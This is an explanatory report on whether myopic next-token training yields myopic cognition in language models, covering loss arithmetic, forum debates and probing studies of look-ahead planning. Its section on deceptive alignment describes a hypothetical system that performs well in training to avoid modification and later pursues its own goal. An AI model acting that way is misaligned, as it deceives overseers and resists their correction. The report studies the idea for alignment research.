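# Myopic training objectives and myopic cognition in learned predictors

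## How a predictor is trained, and the question this raises

A predictor is a system that learns from examples to fill in something missing, such as tomorrow's temperature, the label of a photograph or the next word of a text. The best-known predictors today are transformer language models, neural networks that learn from very large collections of text. Developers usually begin training these models with a *myopic objective*, which scores each output only on its own accuracy.

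*Myopic cognition* is an umbrella term, with several distinct meanings, for reasoning in a trained system that stays within the present output. Anyone who has the training code can read the objective in it, but the cognition, if the word fits, happens in the trained network, whose billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) nobody wrote by hand. The question is whether a myopic objective produces myopic cognition. It arises for any learned predictor, though most of the evidence comes from language models.

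### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, if each word in "The kettle is on the stove" is one token, a model given "The kettle is on the" might assign 0.5 to "stove" and 0.2 to "table", and spread the remaining 0.3 over all other tokens.

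The *per-token loss* is the penalty for one such prediction, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually occurred. "Stove" occurred, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that had given "stove" only 0.01 would have incurred a loss of 4.61, and one that was certain of it would have incurred none. With invented but plausible probabilities, and with the first word as given, the whole sentence comes out like this:

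| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | is | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| The kettle is | on | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The kettle is on | the | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| The kettle is on the | stove | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The loss for the text is the sum of the last column, about 12.72. In symbols, for a text with tokens *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and a model with parameters θ:

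$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the same quantity without the minus sign, as something for training to maximise. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is also minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rest of the sentence as a whole. (The five probabilities multiply to 0.000003, and −ln 0.000003 is again 12.72.)

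A score made of one-token judgements can therefore teach more than short-range patterns. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that, by the chain rule of probability, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts, including texts whose writers settled the last line before they wrote the first. The chain rule does not establish whether training will find such a predictor.

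In training, each prediction starts from the true preceding text. Suppose the text begins "The kettle", but after "The" the model puts most of its probability on "cat". It incurs a high loss, and its next prediction still starts from "The kettle". This is called *teacher forcing*, which *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989). Under teacher forcing, the model's outputs never become its inputs, so its prediction at one position doesn't affect the text it is given at the next.

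When the model is used to generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "cat", the model continues from "The cat". Each output therefore affects later inputs, which never happened in training because the inputs always came from the true text.

People use "next-token prediction" for both training and use, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this has muddled the debate about whether language models can plan. A common complaint is that errors accumulate: a model that gets one token in a hundred wrong has a chance of more than 0.86 of making at least one error in 200 tokens. This complaint is about use, and it rests on the assumption that training has produced a model that is 99 per cent accurate on each token. But training can also fail. The true preceding text sometimes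 reveals part of an answer, and the model can then fit the later tokens by a shortcut without learning to work out the hard early one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two problems, since a model that never learned the early token will probably get it wrong in use, and that error can lead to others.

### Inside the model

For each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. It begins as a code for the token at that position, and a stack of layers then revises it. Most layers include *attention*, an operation that reads from the hidden states at earlier positions, gives some of them more weight than others, and adds the result to the current one. Attention cannot read from later positions, because the model could then look up the token it has to predict. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into probabilities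 for the next token.

From here on, a *forward pass* means the computation a model performs at one position to produce one prediction, though engineers often use the phrase for a run over a whole text. In the example, the forward pass at the second "the" can use the hidden state at "kettle", and the prediction depends on it because without the kettle there is no particular reason to expect a stove.

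The *gradient* lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. A *gradient update* moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training consists of a very large number of these updates, each on a fresh batch of text. The result is a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text.

However, attention connects the positions, so the loss at "stove" also shapes how the model computes its hidden state at "kettle", as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) stresses. The myopic objective scores each *output* only on its own accuracy, but training can also adjust the internal computation at one position to improve later outputs.

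### The training objective and the learned objective

A gradient update depends only on the loss. Many different internal procedures could produce the same low loss, and the update does not distinguish between them. Starting from this fact, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduces terms that separate what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if anything. In the paper's example, designers optimized a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap runs no search and pursues no goal.

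*Risks from Learned Optimization* reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. The training procedure is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible parameters. The trained network may or may not be one. If it is, the paper calls it a "mesa-optimizer" and distinguishes its "mesa-objective" from the "base objective" of the training. This report uses the plainer term *learned objective* for whatever goal, if any, the trained system pursues.

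The two objectives can differ without any sign of it in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent whose learned objective is to reach doors earns the same reward as one whose learned objective is to reach red things. The two agents behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the separation between the loss function and the objective that a model learns to follow internally one of the main distinctions of the paper.

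The same reasoning applies to text prediction. The loss for each token measures only how well the model predicts that token, but a learned objective, if the model has one, need not have the same limit. This conceptual argument shows only that such an objective is possible. The paper's example of a network that plans is TreeQN, a game-playing system whose designers built the planning in. The paper says the conditions under which training would produce an optimizer unaided are very poorly understood.

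### The appeal of a short-sighted system

Interest in myopia came from one worry that paper introduced, under the name *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned system has a learned objective that differs from the training objective. It performs well in training because it would be modified if it performed poorly, and it acts on its own objective once that threat has passed.

In a toy example, a robot moves on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and updates happen only after the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, the update changes its objective to reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. Deception therefore gets the robot to B three times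 instead of once, but only after two episodes in which it doesn't reach B.

Only a system that values later episodes can make that sacrifice. So the first of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deceptive alignment is an objective that extends across parameter updates. The other two are that the system can model the objective that training selects for, and that it expects the threat of modification to end. Without the first condition, a misaligned robot would go straight to B during training. Its objective would still be wrong, but the error would be visible in its behavior, and the next update would act on it.

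In August 2019, two months after the paper, Hubinger turned this into a proposal. His post *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, published under his forum name, evhub (2019), described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question before it, without regard to long-term consequences. He argued that if overseers could verify that a model is myopic in this sense, they could at least rule out deceptive alignment, since such an agent has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. He did not think myopia alone was enough for safety.

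The post drew immediate objections. Abram Demski, another researcher on the forum, replied that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in the first half second if that helped it in the remaining half. His point was that a short horizon limits how far ahead a system's goals extend, but not what it will do to achieve them. This doesn't refute the narrower claim about deception, but it shows that the proposal depends heavily on what exactly the horizon limits.

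### Myopic training and myopic cognition

In the autumn, Demski (2019) took up the idea himself in *Partial Agency*, a post he labelled as very rough intuitions. He observed that training scores predictors one instance at a time. A network might be able to answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. The gradient would penalize the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. The gain on the later question would reinforce whichever parts answered it, whether or not they had helped make it easier. He argued that training therefore tends to remove such sacrifices.

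This argument is about the pressure that training exerts, and Demski said that it does not establish what the trained network will be like. A network that runs its own optimization could give myopic answers throughout training and yet have less myopic values. It could also have myopic values that are very different from the intended ones. In October he wrote a follow-up post, *Defining Myopia*, on what the word should mean.

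*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) explicitly distinguishes myopic cognition from myopic training, and uses "myopia" to mean the former. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it. Xu and Hubinger add that it was unclear at the time precisely what myopic cognition is, which is a problem for anyone hoping to verify it as a safety property.

Xu and Hubinger use a button as their test case. An agent that presses it gains 1 point in the current episode and loses 10 in the next, so an agent that cares only about present reward should press it. Refraining stands in for deception, because it gives up reward now for more reward later. Much of the post describes agents that care only about the present but still refrain. In the most extreme case, the agent's goal is simply not to press the button, a goal it can pursue myopically. Any sequence of actions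 fits some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic can never guarantee safety on its own. Xu and Hubinger doubt that such contrived goals will matter in practice.

### Base models and deployed assistants

In 2026 the question applies directly to base models, which are trained entirely on per-token losses under teacher forcing. It applies only partly to deployed assistants, which start as base models and then go through further training, including reinforcement learning on whole answers. In that stage, the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. In 2023, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* called imitation followed by reinforcement learning the dominant paradigm, and developers still train in that order.

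Reinforcement learning of this kind removes both features that made the first stage myopic. The model's own tokens are now its inputs during training, and a token near the start of an answer can become more probable because of what it led to ten sentences later. Demski made the same distinction, saying that reinforcement learning tracks how helpful a strategy is over time while predictor training does not. The horizon is still finite, since the score covers one answer or one task, but it is far longer than a token.

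If researchers find that an assistant selects the end of a sentence before it writes the beginning, either the per-token loss or the later reinforcement learning may have produced that ability. Testing the assistant's base model would show whether the ability was there before the reinforcement learning.

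## What "myopic" can mean in a trained system

A model that chooses the end of a sentence before writing the beginning is looking ahead. It may do so only to get the current word right, or its learned objective may also cover the later words. It may or may not choose the current word for its effect on later ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes these possibilities and defines a kind of myopia for each.

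It is not clear who wrote that post. The forum lists the pseudonymous researcher janus as the author, and commenters assumed the same, but the text includes thanks to janus for reviewing it. According to a closing note, the ideas came from a human, and GPT-4, a language model, wrote most of the text under that person's direction.

### Three properties

A system has what the post calls *cognitive myopia* if it does not consider the future at all. "No anticipation" is a clearer name, since "myopic cognition" is the umbrella term for all these properties. *Anticipation* means representing likely later outputs to get the present output right. A program that predicts the next word from a table of how often each word follows another has no anticipation. To predict what comes after "the", it looks up the row for "the" and reads off the frequencies.

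*Value myopia* means that the learned objective values only the accuracy of the present output. A value-myopic predictor may have a great deal of information about later words, but it would never make a less accurate prediction now to make later ones more accurate.

*Consequence-blindness* means choosing an output without regard to what that output will cause. A weather forecaster is consequence-blind if she ignores whether her forecast will make people cancel their picnics. She still thinks about tomorrow's weather, and she may care how accurate next week's forecasts are.

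The post discusses these properties because of a concern about instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help with something else. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are the usual examples. A system that has no anticipation or is consequence-blind should have no such goals. The post's claim about value myopia is more tentative. Value myopia seems to rule out deceptive alignment, but in unusual cases a value-myopic agent might still act for the long term, for instance if it is unsure which moment it is in.

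Consequence-blindness does not limit what a model can write. A consequence-blind predictor that continues a novel about a usurper will describe the usurper's schemes, because the novel would. Because these schemes serve only the character, the post separates the predictor's goals from the goals of the characters it predicts. Consequence-blindness constrains only the predictor's goals.

### Predicting a chess move

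Suppose the text is the record of a chess game between two strong players and the next token is White's move. White can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate two moves later. A predictor that only counts pieces will assign the sacrifice a low probability, while one that works out Black's possible replies can find the checkmate and will assign the move a high probability. The per-token loss therefore rewards looking ahead, and the post concludes that language model training gives models a direct incentive to anticipate.

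The predictor that finds the checkmate can still be value-myopic. It works out Black's replies only to predict one move, and it could discard that work immediately afterwards. It can also be consequence-blind. White chose the sacrifice for its consequences on the board, but the predictor only estimates what White chose. The game was over before training began, so no prediction can change Black's reply.

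This example establishes only an incentive. Some strong moves follow familiar patterns, which a model could learn without working through any replies.

### Doing worse now to do better later

Two very different processes could make a predictor slightly less accurate at the current token and more accurate twenty tokens later.

Suppose a student has an hour for ten exam questions and spends only three minutes on an easy one to leave time for a hard one. Her answer is worse than it could have been, but it is the best answer she has. A second student knows the right answer to the easy question but writes a wrong one because she expects the examiner to respond with an easier question next.

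The second student deliberately sacrifices one answer for the sake of a later one. A value-myopic system would not do this, because it places no value on the later answer. A consequence-blind system would not do it either, because the strategy works only through the wrong answer's effect on the examiner.

The first student is only dividing up a limited budget, and training can lead a transformer to do something similar. The loss at later positions also shapes earlier computation, so the model can devote some of its limited capacity at each position to computation that only later positions use. The post infers that a model "can and will implicitly sacrifice" accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later ones, and treats this as an incentive against value myopia.

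That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. The post defines value myopia by what the model cares about, but its argument is about what training has shaped the computation to do. A network could divide its capacity between present and later tokens without having any learned objective, just as a bottle cap keeps water in without aiming to. The term for this division of capacity is *pre-caching*, which means computing something at one position because later positions will need it, though it does not help the present prediction. A model that pre-caches may have a learned objective that covers later tokens, one that covers only the present token, or none at all.

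One reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* wrote that people who worry that a language model is not myopic often have a different idea in mind. They suspect that a model trained to reduce prediction errors will output tokens that make later text more predictable, even if those tokens are not the most likely ones. The reader thought that models are myopic in this respect, regardless of what their attention layers do.

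### Choosing a word because the next one is easy

Suppose a sentence begins "My neighbour drives a". "Ford" is far more likely than "Rolls", but "Rolls" almost guarantees that "Royce" comes next. A predictor that assigns "Rolls" more than its true probability because the following word would be easier to predict is *steering*, which means choosing an output for its effect on what comes later.

Each of the three properties rules out this kind of steering for a different reason. A predictor with no anticipation has no representation of "Royce", so it cannot steer toward that word. A value-myopic predictor may represent both the word and the effect of its own output, but it places no value on making a later prediction easier. A consequence-blind predictor may value later accuracy, but it ignores the effect of its own output.

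Behaviour may not reveal which of these reasons applies. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which takes its central term from the 2023 post, describes a simple game that resembles Xu and Hubinger's button. A system plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its present reward and raises its reward at the next step. A system that cooperates to obtain the later reward is not consequence-blind, but one that defects could be either consequence-blind or value-myopic and fully aware of the effect.

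The 2023 post argues that training on human text works against value myopia but favours consequence-blindness. The text already exists when training starts, so the model's predictions cannot change it. This no longer strictly holds once models train on model-written text. According to the post, people very often confuse improving predictions across a whole text with steering the text to be easier to predict.

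### Oesterheld's toy model

Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, built a small model that makes the difference precise without any attention layers. The training data consist of triplets (*x*, *z*₁, *z*₂). The task is to predict *z*₁ from *x*, and then *z*₂ from *x* and *z*₁. The system has three parts:

- an encoder *f*, which turns *x* into an internal representation *y*;
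- a head *g*₁, which predicts *z*₁ from *y*;
- a head *g*₂, which predicts *z*₂ from *y* and *z*₁.

Two separate predictors could do the same job, but both would have to interpret *x*, and a shared encoder does that only once. Write θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of *f*, *g*₁ and *g*₂, and ℓ for the loss. Training uses two gradients:

$$\nabla_{\theta_0,\theta_1}\, \ell\big(z_1,\; g_1(f(x))\big) \qquad\qquad \nabla_{\theta_0,\theta_2}\, \ell\big(z_2,\; g_2(f(x), z_1)\big)$$

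The *z*₁ in the second formula is the true value from the data, not the output of *g*₁, so this is teacher forcing. The subscripts show which parameters each loss can adjust. The loss on *z*₁ adjusts *f* and *g*₁, and the loss on *z*₂ also adjusts *f*, along with *g*₂.

#### The head *g*₁

Oesterheld illustrates *g*₁'s position with the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (21, 34, 55, 89 and so on). Let *z*₁ be the *x*-th Fibonacci number and *z*₂ the one after it. If *x* is 10, then *z*₁ is 55 and *z*₂ is 89. Suppose *g*₁ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers and *g*₂ is not, but *g*₂ could add 55 and 34 if it had the 34. Then *g*₁ could help *g*₂ by encoding the 34 in the decimals of its own answer, as 55.0000000000034.

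Training will not produce this trick. The head *g*₂ receives the true value, 55, so the hidden digits never reach it. Even if engineers fed the output of *g*₁ into *g*₂, the loss on *z*₂ would still not adjust θ₁. The loss on *z*₁, which does adjust θ₁, would push *g*₁ to drop the extra digits because they make its answer slightly wrong. In the post's terms, training pushes *g*₁ to be value-myopic.

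Training also pushes it to be consequence-blind. Suppose *z*₂ is always 0 when *z*₁ is 0 but is very hard to predict when *z*₁ is 1. A predictor that steered toward easier predictions would output 0 for *z*₁ too often. If *z*₁ is 0 in 20 per cent of the training examples and *g*₁ assigns 0 its true probability of 0.2, its average loss is 0.50. If it assigns 0 a probability of 0.6, its average loss rises to 0.84. *g*₂'s loss does not fall to offset this, because *g*₂ receives the value of *z*₁ from the training data whatever *g*₁ predicts.

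But training does not pressure *g*₁ to stop anticipating. If the best way to predict *z*₁ involves predicting *z*₂, training will shape *g*₁ to predict *z*₂ as well. This happens in the chess case, where *z*₁ is White's move and *z*₂ is Black's reply.

The other head, *g*₂, produces the last output. There are no later outputs for it to improve, so it is under pressure to be myopic in a trivial sense.

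#### The encoder *f*

The encoder, by contrast, is trained on both losses. Suppose one setting of θ₀ gives a loss of 0.2 on *z*₁ and 1.5 on *z*₂, while another gives 0.3 and 0.9. Training favours the second setting because its total loss is lower (1.2 against 1.7), even though it makes the prediction of *z*₁ worse.

In the Fibonacci case, *f* could place 34 in *y*, where *g*₂ can read it directly. If *y* has little room, the 34 takes up space that might have held something useful to *g*₁. Oesterheld concludes that when resources are limited, *f* will sometimes give up accuracy on *z*₁ to gain accuracy on *z*₂. If *z*₁ is easy to predict, *f* will use most of its computation for *z*₂.

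During training, the output of *g*₁ is used only in its own loss, so *f* cannot steer the data to make *z*₂ easier by altering what *g*₁ predicts. The lost accuracy on *z*₁ is a side effect of sharing limited space. In the post's terms, *f* is not value-myopic, though training still pushes it to be consequence-blind.

This last result depends on teacher forcing for *f*, but not for *g*₁. If *g*₂ received the output of *g*₁ during training, the gradient of the second loss could pass back through *g*₁ and adjust *f*. Training would then push *f* to make the output of *g*₁ contain hints for *g*₂. Engineers could prevent this with a stop-gradient, which blocks the gradient at a chosen point in the network.

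David Krueger asked whether a model would sacrifice present accuracy even with infinite capacity. Oesterheld thought not, saying "it's all about capacity constraints". With unlimited capacity, *f* could supply everything that both heads need. How much a real model sacrifices is therefore an empirical question. The *myopia gap* measures how much sharing computation across positions reduces loss. It is the extra loss of the best model in which every position computes only what helps its own prediction.

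In a transformer, the hidden state at an early position roughly corresponds to *y*, since both the present prediction and later positions use it. But no component corresponds exactly to *g*₁, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and training adjusts them based on the losses at all positions. A transformer therefore lacks the protection that *g*₁ gets from having its own parameters, though it still has the protection that comes from teacher forcing.

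Oesterheld's argument, like Demski's, is about training pressure. He adds that training could in principle still favour a model that is aware of its situation and extremely non-myopic in some sense.

### The dispute over the word

Researchers have not agreed on which of these properties to call "myopic". Murphy and Megan, who tested language models for steering in 2022, call a model myopic if it uses what it has learned only to minimise the loss on the token it is generating. They say a non-myopic model can accept a higher loss on that token to lower the total loss over several. The chess predictor is myopic by this definition, no matter how many moves ahead it looks.

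The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in a comment that a model choosing between "a" and "an" has to infer the word after the article, and he described this inference as non-myopic. Murphy replied that the inference still serves only to reduce the loss on the article. A model that infers "orangutan" in order to predict "an" is not giving up accuracy on "an" to do better on "orangutan". He preferred the narrower usage for safety reasons. He wrote that a model that looks ahead only to get the present token right is at least plausibly free of instrumental goals, while a model that trades present accuracy for later accuracy might be on the way to deceptive alignment.

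Gwern and Murphy agree almost entirely about how the model works but disagree about whether to call it myopic. In a further comment, Gwern described the look-ahead as something a model acquires by "attempting to model the next token better", which is close to Murphy's account.

A forum commenter proposed splitting myopia into myopic *perception* and myopic *action*. In the commenter's view, models like GPT predict beyond the current token, so their perception is not myopic, but their action is, because they do not bias the current prediction to make later ones easier. The commenter thought that action was what mattered.

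Another commenter agreed but added that a model may devote less computation to predicting the current token so that it can prepare for later ones. Some transformers, for example, contain a component that copies the previous token into the current hidden state. The copy is of little use for the current prediction and mostly serves later positions. The commenter wrote that the model still outputs the best prediction it has found, but doesn't use all its computation to look for a better one. The first commenter accepted the correction. Together, the two had distinguished anticipation, steering and pre-caching.

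#### An objection from the mathematics of the loss

Murphy and Megan's definition also drew a technical objection. A loss is *proper* if a predictor minimises its expected loss by reporting the true probabilities, and the usual per-token loss is proper. Over two tokens *a* and *b*, the loss is

$$-\log p(a) \;-\; \log p(b \mid a)$$

The true probabilities minimise the expected value of each term separately, so they also minimise the expected value of the sum. For a perfect predictor on fixed data, doing well on the next token therefore never conflicts with doing well on the next two. The commenter concluded that the myopic and non-myopic models do not differ in this case.

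This agrees with Oesterheld's answer to Krueger. Present and later accuracy can conflict only if the predictor is imperfect, for instance because its capacity is limited, or if its outputs change the data. Every real language model is imperfect, so the definition can still apply despite the objection. But the objection does mean that the "compromise" in the definition cannot come from the loss function alone.

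#### How long the present lasts

Another reader would call a language model non-myopic only if it gave something up now for a benefit in future *episodes*, meaning separate texts or tasks. Murphy thought this too narrow and cited Hubinger's distinction between per-step and per-episode myopia. A program that plays chess, rather than predicting moves, shows the difference. If it calculates many moves ahead, it is not myopic per step. But if its training rewards only the result of the current game, that training gives it no incentive to lose this game to win the next one.

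Deceptive alignment requires goals that extend beyond the episode, so per-episode myopia would be enough to exclude it. But Hubinger saw an advantage in the stricter per-step version because it seemed easier to verify. An inspector would only need to detect whether a system plans over several steps, whereas verifying per-episode myopia would require finding out how far ahead it plans.

### Doubts about the concept

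Some readers doubted that the concept was useful. Murphy and Megan had asked models to choose at random between two labelled answers, one offensive and one harmless, and had looked for a bias towards the harmless label. One commenter pointed out that a plain next-token predictor would show the same bias if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive, so it was unclear to them what "non-myopic behaviour" meant. They were also sceptical of abstractions like myopia in general. They wrote that the probability of deceptive alignment is what matters, and that this kind of myopia would probably not be among the five most important things to track.

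Murphy replied that such a prompt could not provide evidence either way, because myopic and non-myopic models would both avoid the offensive answer. Evidence could come only from prompts without that instruction, and only if the model avoided the offensive answer more strongly when it would have to repeat the answer in full. He said he was still thinking about the link to deceptive alignment.

The commenter then described three models with the same bias. The first is given the prompt, the second has learned to imitate the first, and the third was trained with reinforcement learning to avoid offensive conversations. The commenter argued that either all three are myopic or none is, since they all avoid tokens that tend to lead to offensive ones. Murphy distinguished them by their prompts and their training. He considered the bias a likely symptom of non-myopic cognition in a model that was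 trained on whole answers and has no instruction to be inoffensive. He conceded that this was "not an ideal way to check" and that he would have preferred to inspect the cognition directly.

The sceptic is right about the definition. Myopia is supposed to be a property of the trained system, so if two systems perform the same computation, either both are myopic or neither is, however engineers trained them. Murphy's reply works better as a point about evidence, since a system's training history makes some internal computations more likely than others.

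Another commenter called Murphy and Megan's version of the concept more of "a compelling metaphor than a useful technical concept". The commenter's example was beam search, a procedure that keeps several candidate continuations and selects the one with the highest overall probability. Beam search would remove most of the short-sightedness within a sentence, but it is hard to believe it would make a model noticeably more dangerous. Murphy answered that he and Megan were not sure they understood the point and asked for more detail. The example is a strong argument against treating every kind of look-ahead as a warning sign. It is a weaker argument against the separate properties, because beam search adds a search outside the model and leaves the model's learned objective, if it has one, unchanged.

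### Which properties imply which

*No anticipation* comes closest to implying the other two properties. A system that represents nothing about later outputs cannot aim at their accuracy or choose its present output for the effects it would have. Its behaviour could still look like steering, however. If reinforcement learning rewards long conversations, for example, a model might learn to end each answer with a question. Training would have selected that habit for its effect, but the model need not represent the user's reply. If it does not, it is consequence-blind when it chooses its output.

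A system can have *value myopia* without being consequence-blind. For example, a forecasting system might value only the accuracy of today's forecast. If it announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. The system could choose that forecast because announcing it would make it come true. Value myopia does rule out steering events for the sake of later forecasts.

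*Consequence-blindness* does not imply value myopia. The 2023 post mentions Lonely Causal Decision Theory, a proposed rule under which an agent treats every other decision, including its own later ones, as causally independent of its present choice. Such an agent might greatly value the accuracy of its later predictions, but the rule gives it no reason to choose its present output to improve them.

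None of the three properties rules out pre-caching. An encoder like *f* could belong to a system that is value-myopic, consequence-blind or both. Even a system with no anticipation could copy the previous token for later use, since the copy contains no information about later text.

| If a system has | must it lack anticipation? | must it be value-myopic? | must it be consequence-blind? | must it be free of pre-caching? |
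|---|---|---|---|---|
| no anticipation | – | In effect: it cannot aim at later outputs | Yes, when it chooses, though training may have selected a habit for its effects | No: it can copy the previous token for later use |
| value myopia | No: the chess predictor looks ahead | – | No: the bank forecast makes itself true | No: it can contain an encoder like *f* |
| consequence-blindness | No: the chess predictor looks ahead | No: the agent can value later accuracy | – | No: it can contain an encoder like *f* |

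## Thinking ahead to get the present output right

A writer who has just written "an" has usually already chosen the next word, since "an" fits only before a vowel sound. A predictor that can guess that word will therefore predict the article better, so a loss that scores only the article will still reward the guess.

### The argument

The general argument has three premises:

1. Some tokens in ordinary text depend on later ones.
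2. A predictor that infers the later tokens from the context has a lower loss on the present token.
3. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, as long as the network can learn it.

If all three are true, a per-token loss favours anticipation wherever the network can learn it. The first premise is true of language. The choice between "there is" and "there are" depends on whether the noun that follows is singular or plural, and poets choose the words of a line so that it can end in a rhyme.

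The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested language models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Suppose this context makes "accountant" 70 per cent likely as the noun, "auditor" 20 per cent and "bookkeeper" 10 per cent, and that the noun directly follows the article. Adding up over the possible nouns *w* gives the probability of "an":

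$$p(\text{an} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid \text{context})\; p(\text{an} \mid w) = 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$$

A predictor that gives "an" this probability has an expected loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Another predictor might ignore the noun and use only the overall frequencies of the two articles. If "an" makes up 15 per cent of them, a figure chosen for illustration, its expected loss is −0.9 ln 0.15 − 0.1 ln 0.85, or about 1.72 nats. Looking ahead therefore lowers the expected loss on this one token by about 1.4 nats.

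The saving is much smaller when the next article is likely to be the more common "a". If the context makes a noun like "bookkeeper" 90 per cent likely, the first predictor again has an expected loss of 0.33 nats, but the second has only 0.34. Training therefore rewards looking ahead mostly in the minority of cases where the next article is "an".

Only the loss on the article enters this calculation, so the incentive exists even under a purely myopic objective. (The calculation does not prove that a low-loss predictor represents the noun, since a network might learn to go straight from "financial records" to "an".)

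The third premise is the least secure. Gradient updates do not find every useful computation, and a small network's parameters may be better used for something else. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after simpler ways of reducing their loss run out.

### Gwern's trials with GPT-3

In his reply to Murphy and Megan, Gwern tested the article example on GPT-3. One prompt described a fierce orange predator from India and ended with "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 preferred "a", which is right for "tiger". When Gwern forced it to continue from "an", it wrote "Indian tiger", which fits the article and still names a tiger. But "a" is more common than "an" anyway, so the preference for it is weak evidence of thinking ahead.

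The second prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia. Gwern expected a split of about 5:95 between "a" and "an" if the model had inferred "orangutan", and 95:5 if it relied on the general frequency of the articles. The actual split was 55:45, and the model went on to write "orangutan" after either article.

This surprised Gwern, who suggested that the model may have learned the uncertainty from its training text, because many people write "a orangutan", including on some well-known websites. The model may also have allowed for an adjective, since the article has to agree with the next word, as in "a large orangutan". On either explanation, the 45 per cent probability of "an" is still nine times the frequency Gwern assumed for it, so something in the prompt had raised it.

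Anticipation of the word "orangutan" may not explain the choice of "an". The two prompts differ in many words, and Gwern conceded that a phrase like "clever great ape" might favour "an" through ordinary word statistics. He would have preferred prompts that differ only in one token near the beginning that determines the noun at the end. The trials were informal and consisted of two examples, so they make anticipation plausible but are weak evidence for it.

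### Later words in the hidden states

Researchers can also look for later words inside the model, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the model's hidden states. Pal and colleagues used probes in *Future Lens* (2023) to recover tokens the model had not yet produced. A forum commenter cited the paper as a demonstration that language models are not myopic, though Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not describe their finding as planning.

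In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded that models plan their responses even though they are trained only to predict the next token. The researchers trained probes on the hidden states at the prompt, before the model had written anything, and could predict features of the whole response, including its length, the characters in a story and the answer the model would choose at the end of a multiple-choice question.

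Hanna and Ameisen object that predictability does not imply planning. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable many tokens ahead without planning anything. They also repeated one of the experiments with an extra step. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe at the end of the prompt could often identify which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) was between 0.6 and 0.7.

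The extra step was to pair prompts that led to different animals and copy all the hidden states at the end of one prompt into the other. If those states had determined the animal, the second prompt should then have produced the first prompt's animal. That happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model, and usually the animal did not change at all. The models evidently had information about the coming animal at that position but did not rely on it much. The stories also did not require a plan, because the words before the animal were often something like "a small, curious", which suits a fox as well as a mouse.

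In ordinary text, even the information about later tokens seems to fade quickly. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on passages from a large general collection and tested how far ahead the probes could predict the model's own output. Accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess from word frequencies. The probes were linear, so they could miss information in a more complicated form.

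### Articles and verbs in Qwen-3

Because of these doubts, Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. A model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word, and the same representation must shape the words that lead up to it. The second condition comes close to anticipation.

They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". All five models were good at producing "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest produced "a" every time, even where "an" was correct. The largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and the other two fell in between.

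Even the smaller models often produced the expected noun when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, so an inability to produce the nouns does not fully explain their failures. In another test, a prompt described five dogs, four of which left, and small models wrote that there "are 1 dog". They got the number right but did not use it to choose the verb, which comes one token earlier. To anticipate a word, a model must therefore not only be able to produce it, but also compute it early enough and use it in the present prediction.

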